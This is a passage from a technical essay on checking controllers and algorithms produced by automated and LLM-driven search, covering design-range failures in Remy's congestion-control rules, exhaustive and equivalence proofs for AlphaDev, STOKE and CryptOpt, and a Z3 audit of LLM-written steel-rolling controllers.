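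Checking each term against the requirements would expose the heater's fault without a test at 21.5 degrees. The term 10 × (20 − T) and the two limits come from the requirement. The other term depends on the digits after the decimal point, which no requirement mentions, so a reviewer would ask why it is there.

When a person writes code, they can usually say which requirement each line serves. Some details, such as the height at which a lander starts braking, don't follow from the main requirements. Engineers have to document these as "derived requirements" and test them too. A search scores the program as a whole, so it leaves no record of which requirement each line serves.

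An engineer who links the code to requirements afterwards needs a reason for each number that doesn't come from the code itself. For example, Guo and colleagues' 59-line controller brakes at a speed of 0.2 when the craft is below a height of 0.2. If the engineer copies this rule into a derived requirement, the code will meet the requirement even if the number is wrong. A separate calculation, such as one of the craft's stopping distance, could justify the number. Doing this is a reasonable amount of work for 59 lines, but not for an evolved program of 131,159 nodes.

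Neural networks have a similar problem, and a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is drafting a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts software that people design for other people to understand with low-level design by a machine, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The draft instead sets requirements for the learned component's performance, the quality of its data and the process that produced it.

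The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so engineers can't use it for the most critical software. The committee attributes this limit to the uncertainties of a new technology. It has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the scores its actions receive, for a later edition. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and an analysis of reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

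A controller found by search would probably fit neither set of rules. It can't easily meet DO-178C's traceability requirement, and the search resembles reinforcement learning more than learning from labelled examples, because it selects controllers by their scores in trials.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably in the conditions its developer says it can handle, known as its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, and checks that the data are representative. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's first detailed proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them.

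Under such guidance, an assessor could reject the heater's tests without reading its code, because a real room is rarely at exactly a whole degree. Tests at representative temperatures would reveal the fault almost immediately. But they would cover only the program's declared range of 0 to 30 degrees, and a room can get colder or hotter than that.

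## Inputs that nobody anticipated

A search's design range is the range of conditions its test cases come from. If the search that found the heater program tried only rooms between 0 and 30 degrees, nobody has chosen or checked what the program does at 35. The best-documented example of what can happen outside a design range comes from Remy, the MIT program that generates rules for how fast computers should send data.

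### How Remy builds its rules

Computers that share a network link each have to decide when to send their next packet of data. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets wait in a queue at the link, and the network drops packets once the queue is full. Congestion control methods set this timing, and most computers use one built into TCP, the internet's standard protocol for delivering data.

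In 2013, Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina*, described how Remy searches for such a method. An engineer supplies the design range, a model of how often each computer has something to send, and a fitness function, for example:

score = log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

Throughput is the rate at which a sender's data arrives, delay is the average round-trip time of its packets, and δ sets the importance of delay. If δ is 1, halving the delay is worth as much as doubling the throughput.

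A sender that runs Remy's rules updates three quantities whenever the receiver acknowledges a packet:

- the average time between acknowledgements, with recent ones counting most
- the average time between the moments when it sent the acknowledged packets
- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest one so far, which is 1 if there is no queue and 2 if packets are taking twice as long as they need to

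Each rule covers a range of values for each quantity, and three numbers, m, b and r, define its action. The sender multiplies its window (the number of packets it may have unacknowledged at once) by m, adds b, and then waits at least r milliseconds between packets. If m is 0.5 and b is 3, a window of 20 packets shrinks to 13.

The search begins with a single rule for all conditions, with m = 1, b = 1 and r = 0.01. It then works as follows:

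1. Remy simulates the current rules and finds the one that senders use most.
2. It tries about 100 changes to that rule's action on at least 16 networks drawn from the design range, keeps the best change, and repeats this until no change helps.
3. It does the same for the next most-used rule, until it has worked through every rule that the simulations used.
4. After every fourth round of this, it splits the most-used rule into eight, dividing each of the three quantities at a typical value. All eight start with the old rule's action.

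Each split adds seven rules. The three general-purpose rule sets that Winstein and Balakrishnan published had between 162 and 204 rules, so each went through 23 to 29 splits. Each set took a few hours to generate on large servers.

### Rules that the search never improved

Step 3 skips any rule that no simulation used. Such a rule keeps the action it inherited when it was split off, and the search chose that action for other, more common conditions.

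A rule can also be well tuned for only a small part of the conditions it covers. Suppose the search splits a rule where the third quantity, the delay ratio, is 1.3. The new rules above the split cover ratios from 1.3 up to 16,384, the highest value in the table. At that ratio, a packet that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take 27 minutes. If the ratio seldom goes above 2 in the simulations, the search will pick actions that work well between 1.3 and 2, and a sender will use the same actions at a ratio of 10.

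Concentrating on the most-used rules is sensible, and Winstein and Balakrishnan say it is key to making the search fast enough to run. But the finished table doesn't show which actions the search tested millions of times and which are left over from an early split.

### Results inside and outside the design range

The general-purpose rules were designed for 1 to 16 senders, link speeds of 10 to 20 megabits per second (Mbps) and round trips of 100 to 200 milliseconds, and they did very well within this range. With eight senders on a 15 Mbps link, one rule set had 1.7 times the median throughput of Cubic, the Linux default, and less than a third of its queueing delay. It also beat two methods that use equipment inside the network. Winstein and Balakrishnan ran these tests in a different simulator from Remy's, so the results probably did not depend on a flaw in Remy's simulator.

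Two more rule sets show what happens when the assumptions are wrong. One was generated for a link of exactly 15 Mbps and the other for links between 4.7 and 47 Mbps. At 15 Mbps the first set did best of all, but its score fell quickly at other speeds. The second set beat network-assisted Cubic over almost its entire design range, but its performance deteriorated outside that range.

The rules sometimes worked well outside their design range. While travelling, Winstein and Balakrishnan recorded how the download speeds of two American mobile networks varied, then replayed the recordings in the simulator. Speeds ranged from 0 to 50 Mbps and the round trip was 50 milliseconds, both outside the range the general-purpose rules were designed for. With up to eight senders, the rules still narrowly beat the best human-designed methods, which surprised the researchers. The rules' advantage shrank as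 the number of senders grew.

These results don't let an engineer tell in advance which departures from the design range are harmless. Winstein and Balakrishnan, who call a set of rules a RemyCC, write that short of exhaustive testing, "we don't know how to predict the robustness of RemyCCs to unexpected inputs". They add that they can't say whether the rules would "break catastrophically".

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

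In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to generate rules for one kind of network and then ran them on another, testing one assumption at a time.

| What the rules were designed for | Where they ran | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 senders | 100 senders | Very long queues, or repeated packet loss |
| A round trip of exactly 150 ms | 50 to 250 ms | Good performance |
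| A round trip of exactly 150 ms | Below 50 ms | Drastic decline |
| Round trips of 145 to 155 ms | 1 to 300 ms | Good performance |
| One congested link on the route | Two congested links | 17% less throughput than rules designed for two |
| Competitors that all use the same rules | A competitor using ordinary TCP | Less than a fair share of the link |

On links of 22 to 44 Mbps, rules designed for link speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps came within 3% of the throughput of rules designed for just that narrower range, although their queueing delay was 46% higher. The narrowly designed rules performed worse outside their range, so a wrong guess about link speed can do harm, but an engineer can avoid guessing, with little loss of throughput, by specifying a wide range.

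The number of senders is harder to deal with. Rules designed for up to 100 senders have to take spare capacity cautiously, so they waste some of it when only one or two are sending. Rules designed for one or two senders take spare capacity quickly, which is disastrous when a hundred senders do it at once.

The round-trip time results are the strangest. Varying the round trip by only 5 milliseconds in either direction during the search was enough to make the rules work at almost any delay Sivaraman and colleagues tried. This would be hard to guess from the design ranges, which look almost the same with and without the variation.

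### Why feedback makes unexpected inputs worse

When a hundred senders use rules designed for two, the queue overflows and the network drops packets. The senders then resend those packets, which adds to the traffic that caused the loss. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the senders retransmitted more packets than they sent for the first time. They compare this to the congestion collapse that led engineers to add congestion control to TCP, but they think Remy's rules don't carry a substantial risk of catastrophic collapse.

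This kind of failure is typical of control code because a controller's outputs affect its next inputs. If a lander's controller fires the wrong engine, it changes the craft's position, speed and tilt at the next step, whereas a program that sorts one photograph wrongly doesn't change the next photograph.

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions per run and gets one in 10,000 wrong under the conditions it was tested in. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, it would average 0.1 mistakes per run. But suppose the first mistake takes the machine into conditions that no test covered, where the controller gets every decision wrong. About one run in ten would include a mistake, with half the run still to come on average, so the average would rise to about 48 mistakes per run.

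Real controllers are seldom this fragile, because feedback also corrects mistakes. A craft that has drifted left can measure the drift and steer right. Remy's senders measure delay, so they can slow down when a queue builds up, whatever caused it. This may be partly why the rules coped with mobile networks. Whether a controller recovers depends on how it behaves just outside the tested conditions, where its behavior had little effect on its score during the search.

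### Tests on real networks

Winstein and Balakrishnan acknowledged that they couldn't be certain how Remy's rules would perform on real networks without trying them. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) built Pantheon for such trials. It repeatedly ran about a dozen congestion-control methods between computers around the world, including a rule set from the 2014 study that was designed for a hundredfold range of link speeds.

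Their findings are about the methods as a group, not Remy's rules in particular. No method did well everywhere. The ranking changed with the route, the direction of travel and even the day, and many methods didn't behave as their creators had intended and documented. Sprout, which one of the researchers had helped to design for American mobile networks, did well on one route and poorly on others. Three transfers using PCC, another human-designed method, shared a link between Tokyo and Sydney in the ratio 32:4:1, which seems to contradict what its designers had reported about fairness.

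*DeepCC* (2021) reports a more specific test of Remy, on an emulated 12 Mbps link that lost up to 6% of packets at random. The losses made little difference to Remy's rules, as one would expect, since packet loss isn't one of the three quantities they use. But their throughput was consistently low. If these were the general-purpose rules from 2013, that may be partly because the link's 60-millisecond round trip was below their design range.

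### LLM-driven searches for network and systems rules

Recent searches often start from a method that people wrote. For *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had four LLMs each write 3,000 variants of BBR, a widely used congestion-control method, and scored them in 408 emulated network conditions covering broadband, satellite, 4G and 5G. *Utility Function is All You Need* (2026) describes a narrower search, in which an LLM writes only the formula that defines an existing method's goal. These searches cover a wider range of network conditions than Remy's or are more constrained, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

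An unexpected input might also crash the program. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent write ten programs that decide what to remove from a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. One of the programs could release the same piece of memory twice, which can corrupt memory or cause a crash. The tests never triggered this error.

The Vulcan system prevents such errors by making the LLM write in a restricted language with no direct access to memory and no unlimited loops. Every valid program in this language finishes and uses memory safely on every input, as long as the library functions it calls do too. This doesn't guarantee that the program makes good decisions.

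Some of Vulcan's results held up under new conditions. One search looked for a rule to choose which data to move into a computer's fastest memory, and it tested candidates on an emulator with a single application. On real hardware, the winning rule made that application 14.2% faster than a human-designed rule did, and it matched the human-designed rule on three other applications. A rule that another search had tuned for one application did slightly worse on that application than the human-designed rule.

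The first of these rules is short enough to show why unexpected inputs needn't always be a mystery:

score = fast × (1 + 0.55 × min(fast / slow, 2.5))

Here "fast" and "slow" are two averages of how often the computer has used a piece of data, and "fast" gives more weight to recent use. A sudden burst of activity raises fast / slow, but the formula caps the ratio at 2.5, so an engineer can see that the bracket never exceeds 2.375, even for bursts the search never tried. It would take much more work to establish a similar limit for 162 rules that affect each other through the network.

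### Random inputs and inputs chosen to cause failure

If a finished program passes 3,000 new random tests, it probably fails on less than 0.1% of inputs like those in the tests. It could still fail on almost a thousand of every million such inputs. An attacker who finds one failing input can send it repeatedly, and the program will fail every time. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore useful evidence if future inputs come from the same source as the tests, but very weak evidence if an attacker chooses them.

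Rare failures can matter even without an opponent. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, used LLM-driven search to find rules for accepting or rejecting requests to a busy AI service, and tested them on real request streams from later days. Rules selected for their average score admitted about 30% more value than accepting requests in order of arrival, but they did worse than this simple method on 7.5% of streams. Most of these streams were short. The rules rejected low-value requests to leave room for better ones, but the stream ended before those arrived.

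Adding difficult streams to the search didn't help, because a rule could still fail on some streams and have a high average. The rules then did worse than the simple method on 10.4% of streams. The search worked when it compared each candidate with the simple method on every stream and scored it by its average result on the worst 5% of these comparisons. The resulting rules did worse on fewer than one stream in 10,000, but their average gain fell to 12.3%. A human-designed rule gained 6.2% and never did worse in the tests. Karimi and colleagues can also certify an improvement with 99% confidence, using about 28,000 new test cases, but the certificate holds only while the inputs come from the same distribution.

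Searched rules can lose all their advantage when the distribution of inputs changes. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) tested bin-packing rules that LLM-driven searches had tuned on one distribution of item sizes on five others. In one set of tests, rules from three standard searches used between 3.3% and 4.8% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the simple rule of always choosing the tightest fit used 1.9% more. The searched rules beat the simple one on one of the five distributions. Liu and colleagues then made the search look for difficult cases close to its original ones and add them to its tests, which reduced the average excess to 1.7% at the best setting they tried.

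In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took 30 programs that LLM-driven searches had evolved from human-written ones, and searched for valid inputs on which the evolved program did worse than the original. They found 49 weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it crashed or gave an invalid result, and in 6 its decisions were worse.

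One of the original programs assigns each AI model to the least loaded processor, which it finds by checking every processor once. An evolved version compares every processor with all the others before each assignment. With 100 models and 1,000 processors, the number of steps rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The benchmark didn't penalise the extra steps, but a slow scheduler can leave a data centre running on an outdated plan, and an attacker could use large inputs like this to tie up its computers.

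When Zhou and colleagues fed these weaknesses back into the search, the final programs avoided them but sometimes lost much of their improvement over the human versions. The study doesn't show that people would have done better, because it had no programs written by engineers who were trying to beat the same benchmark. Such an engineer might also have written a slower program.

Rules designed by people can also fail on inputs chosen to expose their weaknesses. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, studied a rule that Microsoft has used to route network traffic. The rule sends small flows along their shortest paths first and then finds the best routes for the rest, which can leave too little capacity for large flows. On one large network, a tool that looks for bad cases found traffic for which the rule's result was 46% worse than the best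 possible one. An LLM-driven search that was given such cases from a smaller network reduced the gap to 27%.

### What human authors know about their assumptions

People who write control code can explain their assumptions, which helps others predict where the code will fail but doesn't prevent the failure. The designers of ordinary TCP assumed that a lost packet means the network is congested, so a sender that loses one cuts its window in half. Anyone who knows this can predict that TCP will be needlessly slow on a wireless link that loses packets at random. *PCC* (2014) makes this criticism of TCP and a similar one of Remy. In both, a fixed table or formula maps events to actions, and the sender never checks whether its actions helped.

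But an engineer can know the reason for each rule and still not know how a whole network of senders will behave. Winstein and Balakrishnan note that TCP's behaviour is still hard to explain when transfers start and stop, and that nobody knows exactly what goal it serves. Engineers who want a new kind of network to work well with TCP must rely on dozens of pages of loose guidelines. Sivaraman and colleagues add that the assumptions underlying human-designed methods usually can't be stated exactly. Remy's users must state their assumptions in numbers before the search can start, and can change them and run the search again.

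Stated assumptions can be wrong as well. Cloud companies sell spare computers cheaply but can take them back at any time. A well-regarded human-designed scheduler decides when a job should use them. Its designers assumed the cheap computers would be unreliable, so it switches to expensive ones whenever a job falls behind schedule. When Dwivedula and colleagues tested it on 21,600 simulated jobs, it cost more than a simple greedy rule on 52% of them. Vulcan's scheduler tracked how often cheap computers had been available recently, and saved almost five times as much on average.

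Once people identify a wrong assumption, they know what to change. *Robustifying Measurement-Based Congestion Control Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of BBR, which performs badly when network delays fluctuate. The researchers worked out an explanation and based a correction on it. In simulations, the corrected BBR balanced throughput and delay better than the original, which supports their explanation.

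People can sometimes do the same for searched code. Karimi and colleagues traced the failures on short request streams to a few LLM-written lines that estimated how many requests were still to come. Remy's rules contain no such lines. An engineer can see that a network has more senders than the rules were designed for, but has to run the rules to find out what they will do there.

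## Proving the program correct instead of testing it

A test checks one input, so even millions of tests leave out most of the inputs a controller could receive, while a proof can cover them all. For the heater program that runs at full power at 21.5 degrees, an engineer could use a proof tool to try to show that the power equals 10 × (20 − T), limited to between 0 and 100, at every temperature T from 0 to 30 degrees. The proof would fail because the claim is false, and the tool could return a temperature at which the program goes wrong, even if nobody had thought to test 21.5.

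The engineer has to supply the formula, which is the program's specification, and the proof covers only what the specification states. A proof for temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees doesn't cover 35 degrees or a thermometer that sticks at 18. Many proofs also establish only partial correctness, which means any answer the program returns is right, but the program may still crash halfway or never finish.

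### Why loops need invariants

A controller repeats the same steps indefinitely, so nobody can prove anything about it by going through the rounds one at a time. Proofs about loops usually depend on an invariant, a condition that is true every time the program reaches a particular point. Suppose a program changes a heater's power gradually:

```
power = 0
repeat every minute:
    if cold and power < 100: power = power + 5
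    if warm and power > 0: power = power - 5
```

The engineer wants to prove that the power always stays between 0 and 100. The obvious approach is to show that it starts in this range and that any round that begins in this range also ends in it. The second step fails because the program would raise a power of 98 to 103 on a cold minute. The power never actually reaches 98, but the engineer has to prove that too.

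A stronger invariant, that the power is a multiple of 5 between 0 and 100, solves the problem. This is true at the start, when the power is 0. If it is true before a round and the power is below 100, the power is at most 95, so adding 5 takes it to 100 at most. If the power is above 0, it is at least 5, so subtracting 5 can't take it below 0. The power therefore always stays in range, whatever the weather.

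Whoever wrote this program probably chose a step of 5 because it divides evenly into 100, and could explain that to a colleague. A search might try steps of 5, 6 and 7 and keep whichever scored best in simulated rooms, without producing an invariant. If 7 scored best, no invariant could prove that the power stays at or below 100, because 14 cold minutes would bring it to 98 and the next would bring it to 105.

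An engineer can still look for invariants in code found by search. For the program above, a tool could list the 21 values that the power can take. An LLM could also suggest invariants. A proof tool can check an invariant, unlike an ordinary comment, so a wrong suggestion does little harm. Programmers can also get their own invariants wrong, as happened with TimSort, a widely used sorting routine. But the number of possible invariants grows quickly with the number of variables, so knowing what the author relied on saves a lot of work.

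Some searched programs have no loops, and researchers have proved several of these correct without needing any loop invariants.

### Checking every case

The simplest proof is to run the program on every possible input. A routine that sorts three 32-bit integers has about 8 × 10^28 possible inputs, which is too many to run one by one, but for some such routines nearly all of these inputs are equivalent.

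*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev built sorting routines from a processor's basic instructions, adding one at a time and scoring the results for correctness and speed. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version used for comparison. The correctness score for this task came from running each candidate on all combinations of three-element sequences, according to *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023).

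Proving the sorting routine correct is feasible because it only compares numbers and moves them. In both (4, 2, 9) and (5000, −7, 80000), the middle value comes first, the smallest second and the largest third. Every comparison has the same result for both sequences, so the routine makes the same moves, and if it sorts one it sorts the other. Three numbers have only 13 such patterns: six in which all three differ, six in which exactly two are equal, and one in which all three are equal. A routine that passes one test for each pattern is correct for all integers. Five numbers have 541 patterns and eight have 545,835, which a computer can still check quickly.

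The patterns with equal numbers matter because a routine could do one thing if a is less than b and another if a is greater, but omit the case where they are equal. It might then sort the other six patterns correctly and fail on these.

The argument fails if the routine does arithmetic on the numbers or compares them with a constant. An otherwise correct routine containing the line "if a = 812, return 0" would pass any 13 tests that didn't use 812. An engineer therefore has to check which instructions the routine contains as well as what it does.

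The comparisons also have to order the numbers correctly. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presents a hand-written routine that sorts three numbers with 15 instructions. A processor stores −1 and 4,294,967,295 as the same bits, so a program has to use different instructions depending on whether its numbers can be negative. Neri declares the inputs as integers that can be negative, but the routine as printed uses the instructions for numbers that can't. If it receives −1, 0 and 1, it returns 0, 1 and −1. Thirteen tests without negative numbers would not reveal this error.

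Neri challenged another exhaustive proof, in which Mankowitz and colleagues went through roughly 10^32 programs, using shortcuts to rule many out, and concluded that no program with fewer than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. Besides the 15-instruction routine, Neri gives a 14-instruction one that contains a loop. It reads the same memory location more than once, which the rules of AlphaDev's search did not allow. If the exhaustive check followed the same rules, it did not cover programs like this one.

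Some of AlphaDev's savings also depend on earlier steps in the program. One step in sorting three values A, B and C has to put the smallest first. AlphaDev saved an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B. This is right only if B is no greater than C, which an earlier step ensures. If the shortened step received (2, 3, 1) directly, it would return (2, 3, 2), losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. Another shortcut, in the routine for eight numbers, works only if one value is at least as large as the smaller of two others.

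Mankowitz and colleagues worked out what the shortest routines did and translated them into C++ for LLVM's standard library. The search had found a routine with a shortened step that relies on its last two values already being in order. People identified this condition and wrote it in a comment above the step in LLVM's source code. The routine for three numbers puts those two values in order first, and the routine for five uses the step three times, each time after other steps have ordered its last two values. A maintainer who wants to rearrange the steps can learn from the comment which condition to preserve.

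The code Google DeepMind published for *AlphaDev* includes sorting routines of up to 91 instructions and a file of tests for them. AlphaDev also found a routine that decodes integers stored in a common data format about three times as fast as the human version, but this routine isn't suitable for exhaustive checking. Decoding involves arithmetic on the input, so a few patterns can't stand for all inputs. The search instead tested candidates on only 80 inputs, which covered common uses.

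Most control code is more like the decoder than the sorting routines. A simple thermostat is an exception. If its thermometer reports tenths of a degree from −40 to 60, there are 1,001 possible readings, and the furnace is either on or off, so an engineer can check all 2,002 cases. The lander's controller receives six continuous measurements and two leg sensors. If each continuous measurement had only 1,000 possible values, checking all 4 × 10^18 cases at a million a second would take more than 100,000 years. Even then, the engineer would know only that each single decision was correct, not that a series of them lands the craft.

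### Proving that two programs are equivalent

When a search is only meant to speed up a trusted program, as in STOKE, that program serves as the specification. Schkufza and colleagues designed STOKE's validator to describe both the trusted program and the one the search found as formulas relating the final contents of registers and memory to the initial contents. The validator then uses a theorem prover to check whether the two programs could start from the same state and end with different results. If the prover shows that they can't, the programs are equivalent.

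The proof needs no loop invariants because STOKE works only on code without loops, where each instruction runs at most once. Even so, the prover could not handle several 64-bit multiplications in one program. The validator therefore treats multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs. This simplification never makes it accept a wrong program, but it may reject a correct one because it can't prove, for example, that x × 2 equals x + x.

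In 2023, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, applied the same idea to programs of up to 1,281 instructions. CryptOpt speeds up the arithmetic used in encryption. Programmers often write this code by hand because compilers produce slow versions, and a mistake can compromise security. The process has three steps:

1. A compiler called Fiat Cryptography turns a mathematical description of the arithmetic into a simple program. The compiler has a computer-checked proof that its output is correct, and all major web browsers use code it has generated.
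2. CryptOpt writes a random machine-code version of that program and then makes random changes, either reordering operations or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. It times each new version on the actual processor and keeps it unless it is slower. One search tries 200,000 changes.
3. A checker compares the fastest version with the program from step 1. It runs both with symbols such as x and y in place of numbers, and simplifies the results with algebraic rules, such as the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. If both outputs reduce to the same expression, the programs agree on every input.

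The changes in step 2 are supposed to preserve what the program computes, and if one didn't, the checker would reject the resulting program. Kuepper and colleagues also proved the checker correct in Coq, a system for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The generated code ran 1.74 times as fast on average as the output of GCC, a standard compiler. An engineer might never find out why one order of several hundred instructions is faster than another, but this doesn't affect whether the code is correct.

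These programs are much easier to verify because they have no loops or branches and use memory in very regular ways. Checking took less than a tenth of a second for the easiest functions and more than five minutes for the hardest.

The method also needs a trusted program to compare with. Kuepper and colleagues optimised code from a Bitcoin library, and the result was 4% faster on average than assembly code that experts had tuned by hand. But they couldn't use the checker on it, because they had no matching program from Fiat Cryptography. The main theorem doesn't cover timing either, although an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a program takes. To protect against this, Kuepper and colleagues rely on a separate argument that the permitted changes never make branches or memory accesses depend on secrets.

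An engineer adapting a trusted controller to a slower processor could use an equivalence proof to show that the new version behaves like the original. Such a proof doesn't help when the search is meant to improve the controller's behaviour, because a lander controller that lands successfully more often than the original is not equivalent to it.

### Turning failed proofs into tests

When STOKE's prover finds that two programs are not equivalent, it returns a starting state from which they give different results. STOKE adds this counterexample to its tests. The same method works with any specification that a prover can handle:

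1. Search for a program that passes all the current tests.
2. Ask the prover whether the program meets the specification on every input.
3. If the prover finds an input on which it doesn't, add that input to the tests and return to step 1. If the prover shows that there is none, stop.

Suppose a search for the heater program starts with tests at whole degrees and finds the program that fails between them. The prover might return 21.5 degrees as a counterexample. The search could then find a program that is right at 21.5 but still wrong at 21.6, and the prover would return 21.6 or some other failing temperature, so a program that is right only on the tests can't pass.

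When a program is proved correct, the evidence is the proof, so using failed tests to select the next program doesn't weaken that evidence. The proof is equally good whether the search tried one candidate or a million.

The tests are still necessary because proofs are slow. STOKE starts with 32 tests by default and can run almost 500,000 tests a second, at least 5,000 times the number of proofs it can attempt in that time. Schkufza and colleagues found that, in practice, STOKE needed few failed proofs to arrive at a set of tests that predicted correctness well.

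Tests also guide the search by helping to estimate which of two wrong programs is closer to being right, whereas a prover may show only that both are wrong. STOKE makes this estimate by counting the wrong bits in each program's output, but the count can be misleading. If the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong in each test, even though it does none of the rounding.

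A prover inside the search can guarantee that the result meets the specification. But an engineer still has to write the specification for a controller that is meant to do something new, and a study of steel rolling shows that leaving out one line can matter a great deal.

### Steel controllers with proved safety properties

A rolling mill thins a hot steel slab by passing it between rollers several times. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It has to reach the target thickness while aiming for a particular temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel). In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to search for Python controllers. The LLM proposed strategies, wrote the code, and revised it using detailed simulator results from eight rolling jobs.

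The best controller from 52 searches scored 55.5 on those jobs, while a simple hand-coded baseline scored 41.0. The baseline removes 80% of the permitted amount on each pass until the slab is close to the target, then removes the rest. It always waits ten seconds and chooses the rolling speed from a short table. Siboni and colleagues point out that a more carefully engineered baseline might have narrowed the gap.

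They then audited 174 controllers: 18 from the run that had produced the best one, and 156 from a separate series of searches. The audit tool translated each program into logical constraints and used Z3, an automatic prover, to look for inputs that violated a property. If Z3 could show that there were none, the property was proved for the whole range of inputs. It proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers:

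- The controller never makes the slab thinner than the target.
- It never removes more in one pass than the mill's limit.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

An audit took a median of 0.05 seconds, but the search had little to do with how easy the proofs were. Before each pass, the simulator lists the permitted reductions, which never exceed the mill's limit, 70% of the current thickness, or the amount still to be removed. Z3 could prove the three properties by showing that every reduction on the list satisfies them, and the simulator enforces the list whatever the controller returns. The guarantee therefore comes mostly from limits that people wrote. This is a sensible way to make a machine safe, but a controller that always returned a reduction of zero would also satisfy all three properties.

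#### How the best controller stalled

Siboni and colleagues next tried the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The best controller failed to finish five of them. On one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, and the slab had reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm:

1. The controller still had to remove 3.400015 mm. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest was 3.4 mm.
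2. The controller has a finishing rule that removes everything left if this is no more than the largest permitted reduction. The remaining thickness was 0.000015 mm too much, so the rule didn't apply.
3. Another rule then chose a reduction based on the grain size. It asked for about 9.5% of the current thickness, which rounds to 0.5 mm.
4. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab stayed at 5.400015 mm. The controller made the same request on every later pass until the job ended at the limit of 25 passes.

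The controller satisfied all three safety properties throughout this. A safety property is a condition on what must never happen, so a controller that does nothing useful can satisfy it. None of the 11 properties in Siboni and colleagues' full list required progress, but they give another that would have caught the stall: if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm reduction is permitted, the controller must remove at least 1 mm.

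The proofs covered targets from 5 to 15 mm, which excluded the 2 mm target. But the same fault occurs within that range. With a target of 5 mm and a thickness of 7.05 mm, the controller commands the removal of 0.7 mm when it could remove 2 mm. The progress property would therefore have been false even for ordinary targets.

Siboni and colleagues write that the method behind the safety proofs could check this property too. That may be difficult. Z3 could prove safety without the code that chooses a reduction, because every permitted reduction is safe. But some permitted reductions make no progress, so a proof of progress would have to include that code, which the audit tool could not translate in any of the 174 controllers. The tool would probably have had to use its 207 test inputs instead, and these might have missed the fault.

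The hand-coded baseline finished 40 of the 42 jobs, and the best searched controller finished 37. On the six jobs with thin targets, the baseline averaged 33.1 points and the searched controller −17.2. Over all 42 jobs, the searched controller still had the higher average, with 41.8 points against the baseline's 37.2. Siboni and colleagues did better than either by simulating a set of four searched controllers on each job and using the best result. This completed 41 jobs with one set and all 42 with another set of four, from the other group of searches.

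A person could easily have written the faulty finishing rule, since programmers often forget that a computed value may be slightly larger than expected. The stall is also easy to understand once somebody has seen it. But the search didn't supply a statement that each pass should make progress, which might have led somebody to check whether it did.

The properties restrict the controller's commands but not the resulting force and torque, which also matter in a steel mill. Over 81 ordinary jobs, the best controller exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, and the baseline did so four times. The search's score penalised these violations, but better temperatures and grain sizes could offset the penalty.

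#### The faults in the audit tool

Siboni and colleagues also found that their audit tool had wrongly proved a property for 63 controllers, including the best one. The property was that a thicker slab should never lead to a smaller reduction. When the tool came to a line it couldn't translate, it kept the variable's earlier value. The best controller set its reduction in code that the tool couldn't translate, so the tool treated the reduction as always zero. A reduction that is always zero doesn't get smaller as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 proved the property.

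In fact, the best controller violates the property. With a 5 mm target, it commands a 2 mm reduction at a thickness of 7.00 mm, but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The same defect had made the tool wrongly report counterexamples for another 45 controllers. After the researchers fixed the defect, Z3 could neither prove nor disprove the property for any of the 174 controllers, so the tool tested it instead. Thirteen controllers failed the tests, but the best one passed because none of the test inputs revealed the violation.

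A second property required a controller to wait longer when the steel's grains were too small. The audit tool initially proved this for all 174 controllers because it compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller. The corrected tool proved it for 98.

Siboni and colleagues conclude that tools for verifying generated code need tests of their own. CryptOpt's developers went further and proved their checker correct, but it only had to handle a small language without branches. The steel controllers use ordinary Python, and a tool that covers more of a language has more places where such mistakes can occur. These faults can occur no matter who wrote the controller, but an engineer who knew how it chose its reductions would have been more likely to distrust a proof about a constant zero.

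Apart from its proofs, the audit found that 92 of the 174 controllers never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature during the tests. An engineer would want to know this before choosing a controller.

### Proof as the fitness function

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT and one of CryptOpt's developers, argues that searches should use proof as a fitness function. Natural selection can take an animal's whole lifetime to determine its fitness, and a test covers a program's behaviour in only one situation. A proof can cover every situation the program might encounter, and a computer can check a finished proof quickly. Other people can repeat the check, so they don't need to trust the program's developer. Chlipala suggests having an LLM propose the changes in a system like CryptOpt. No change would be too strange to try, because the checker would reject any that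 didn't work.

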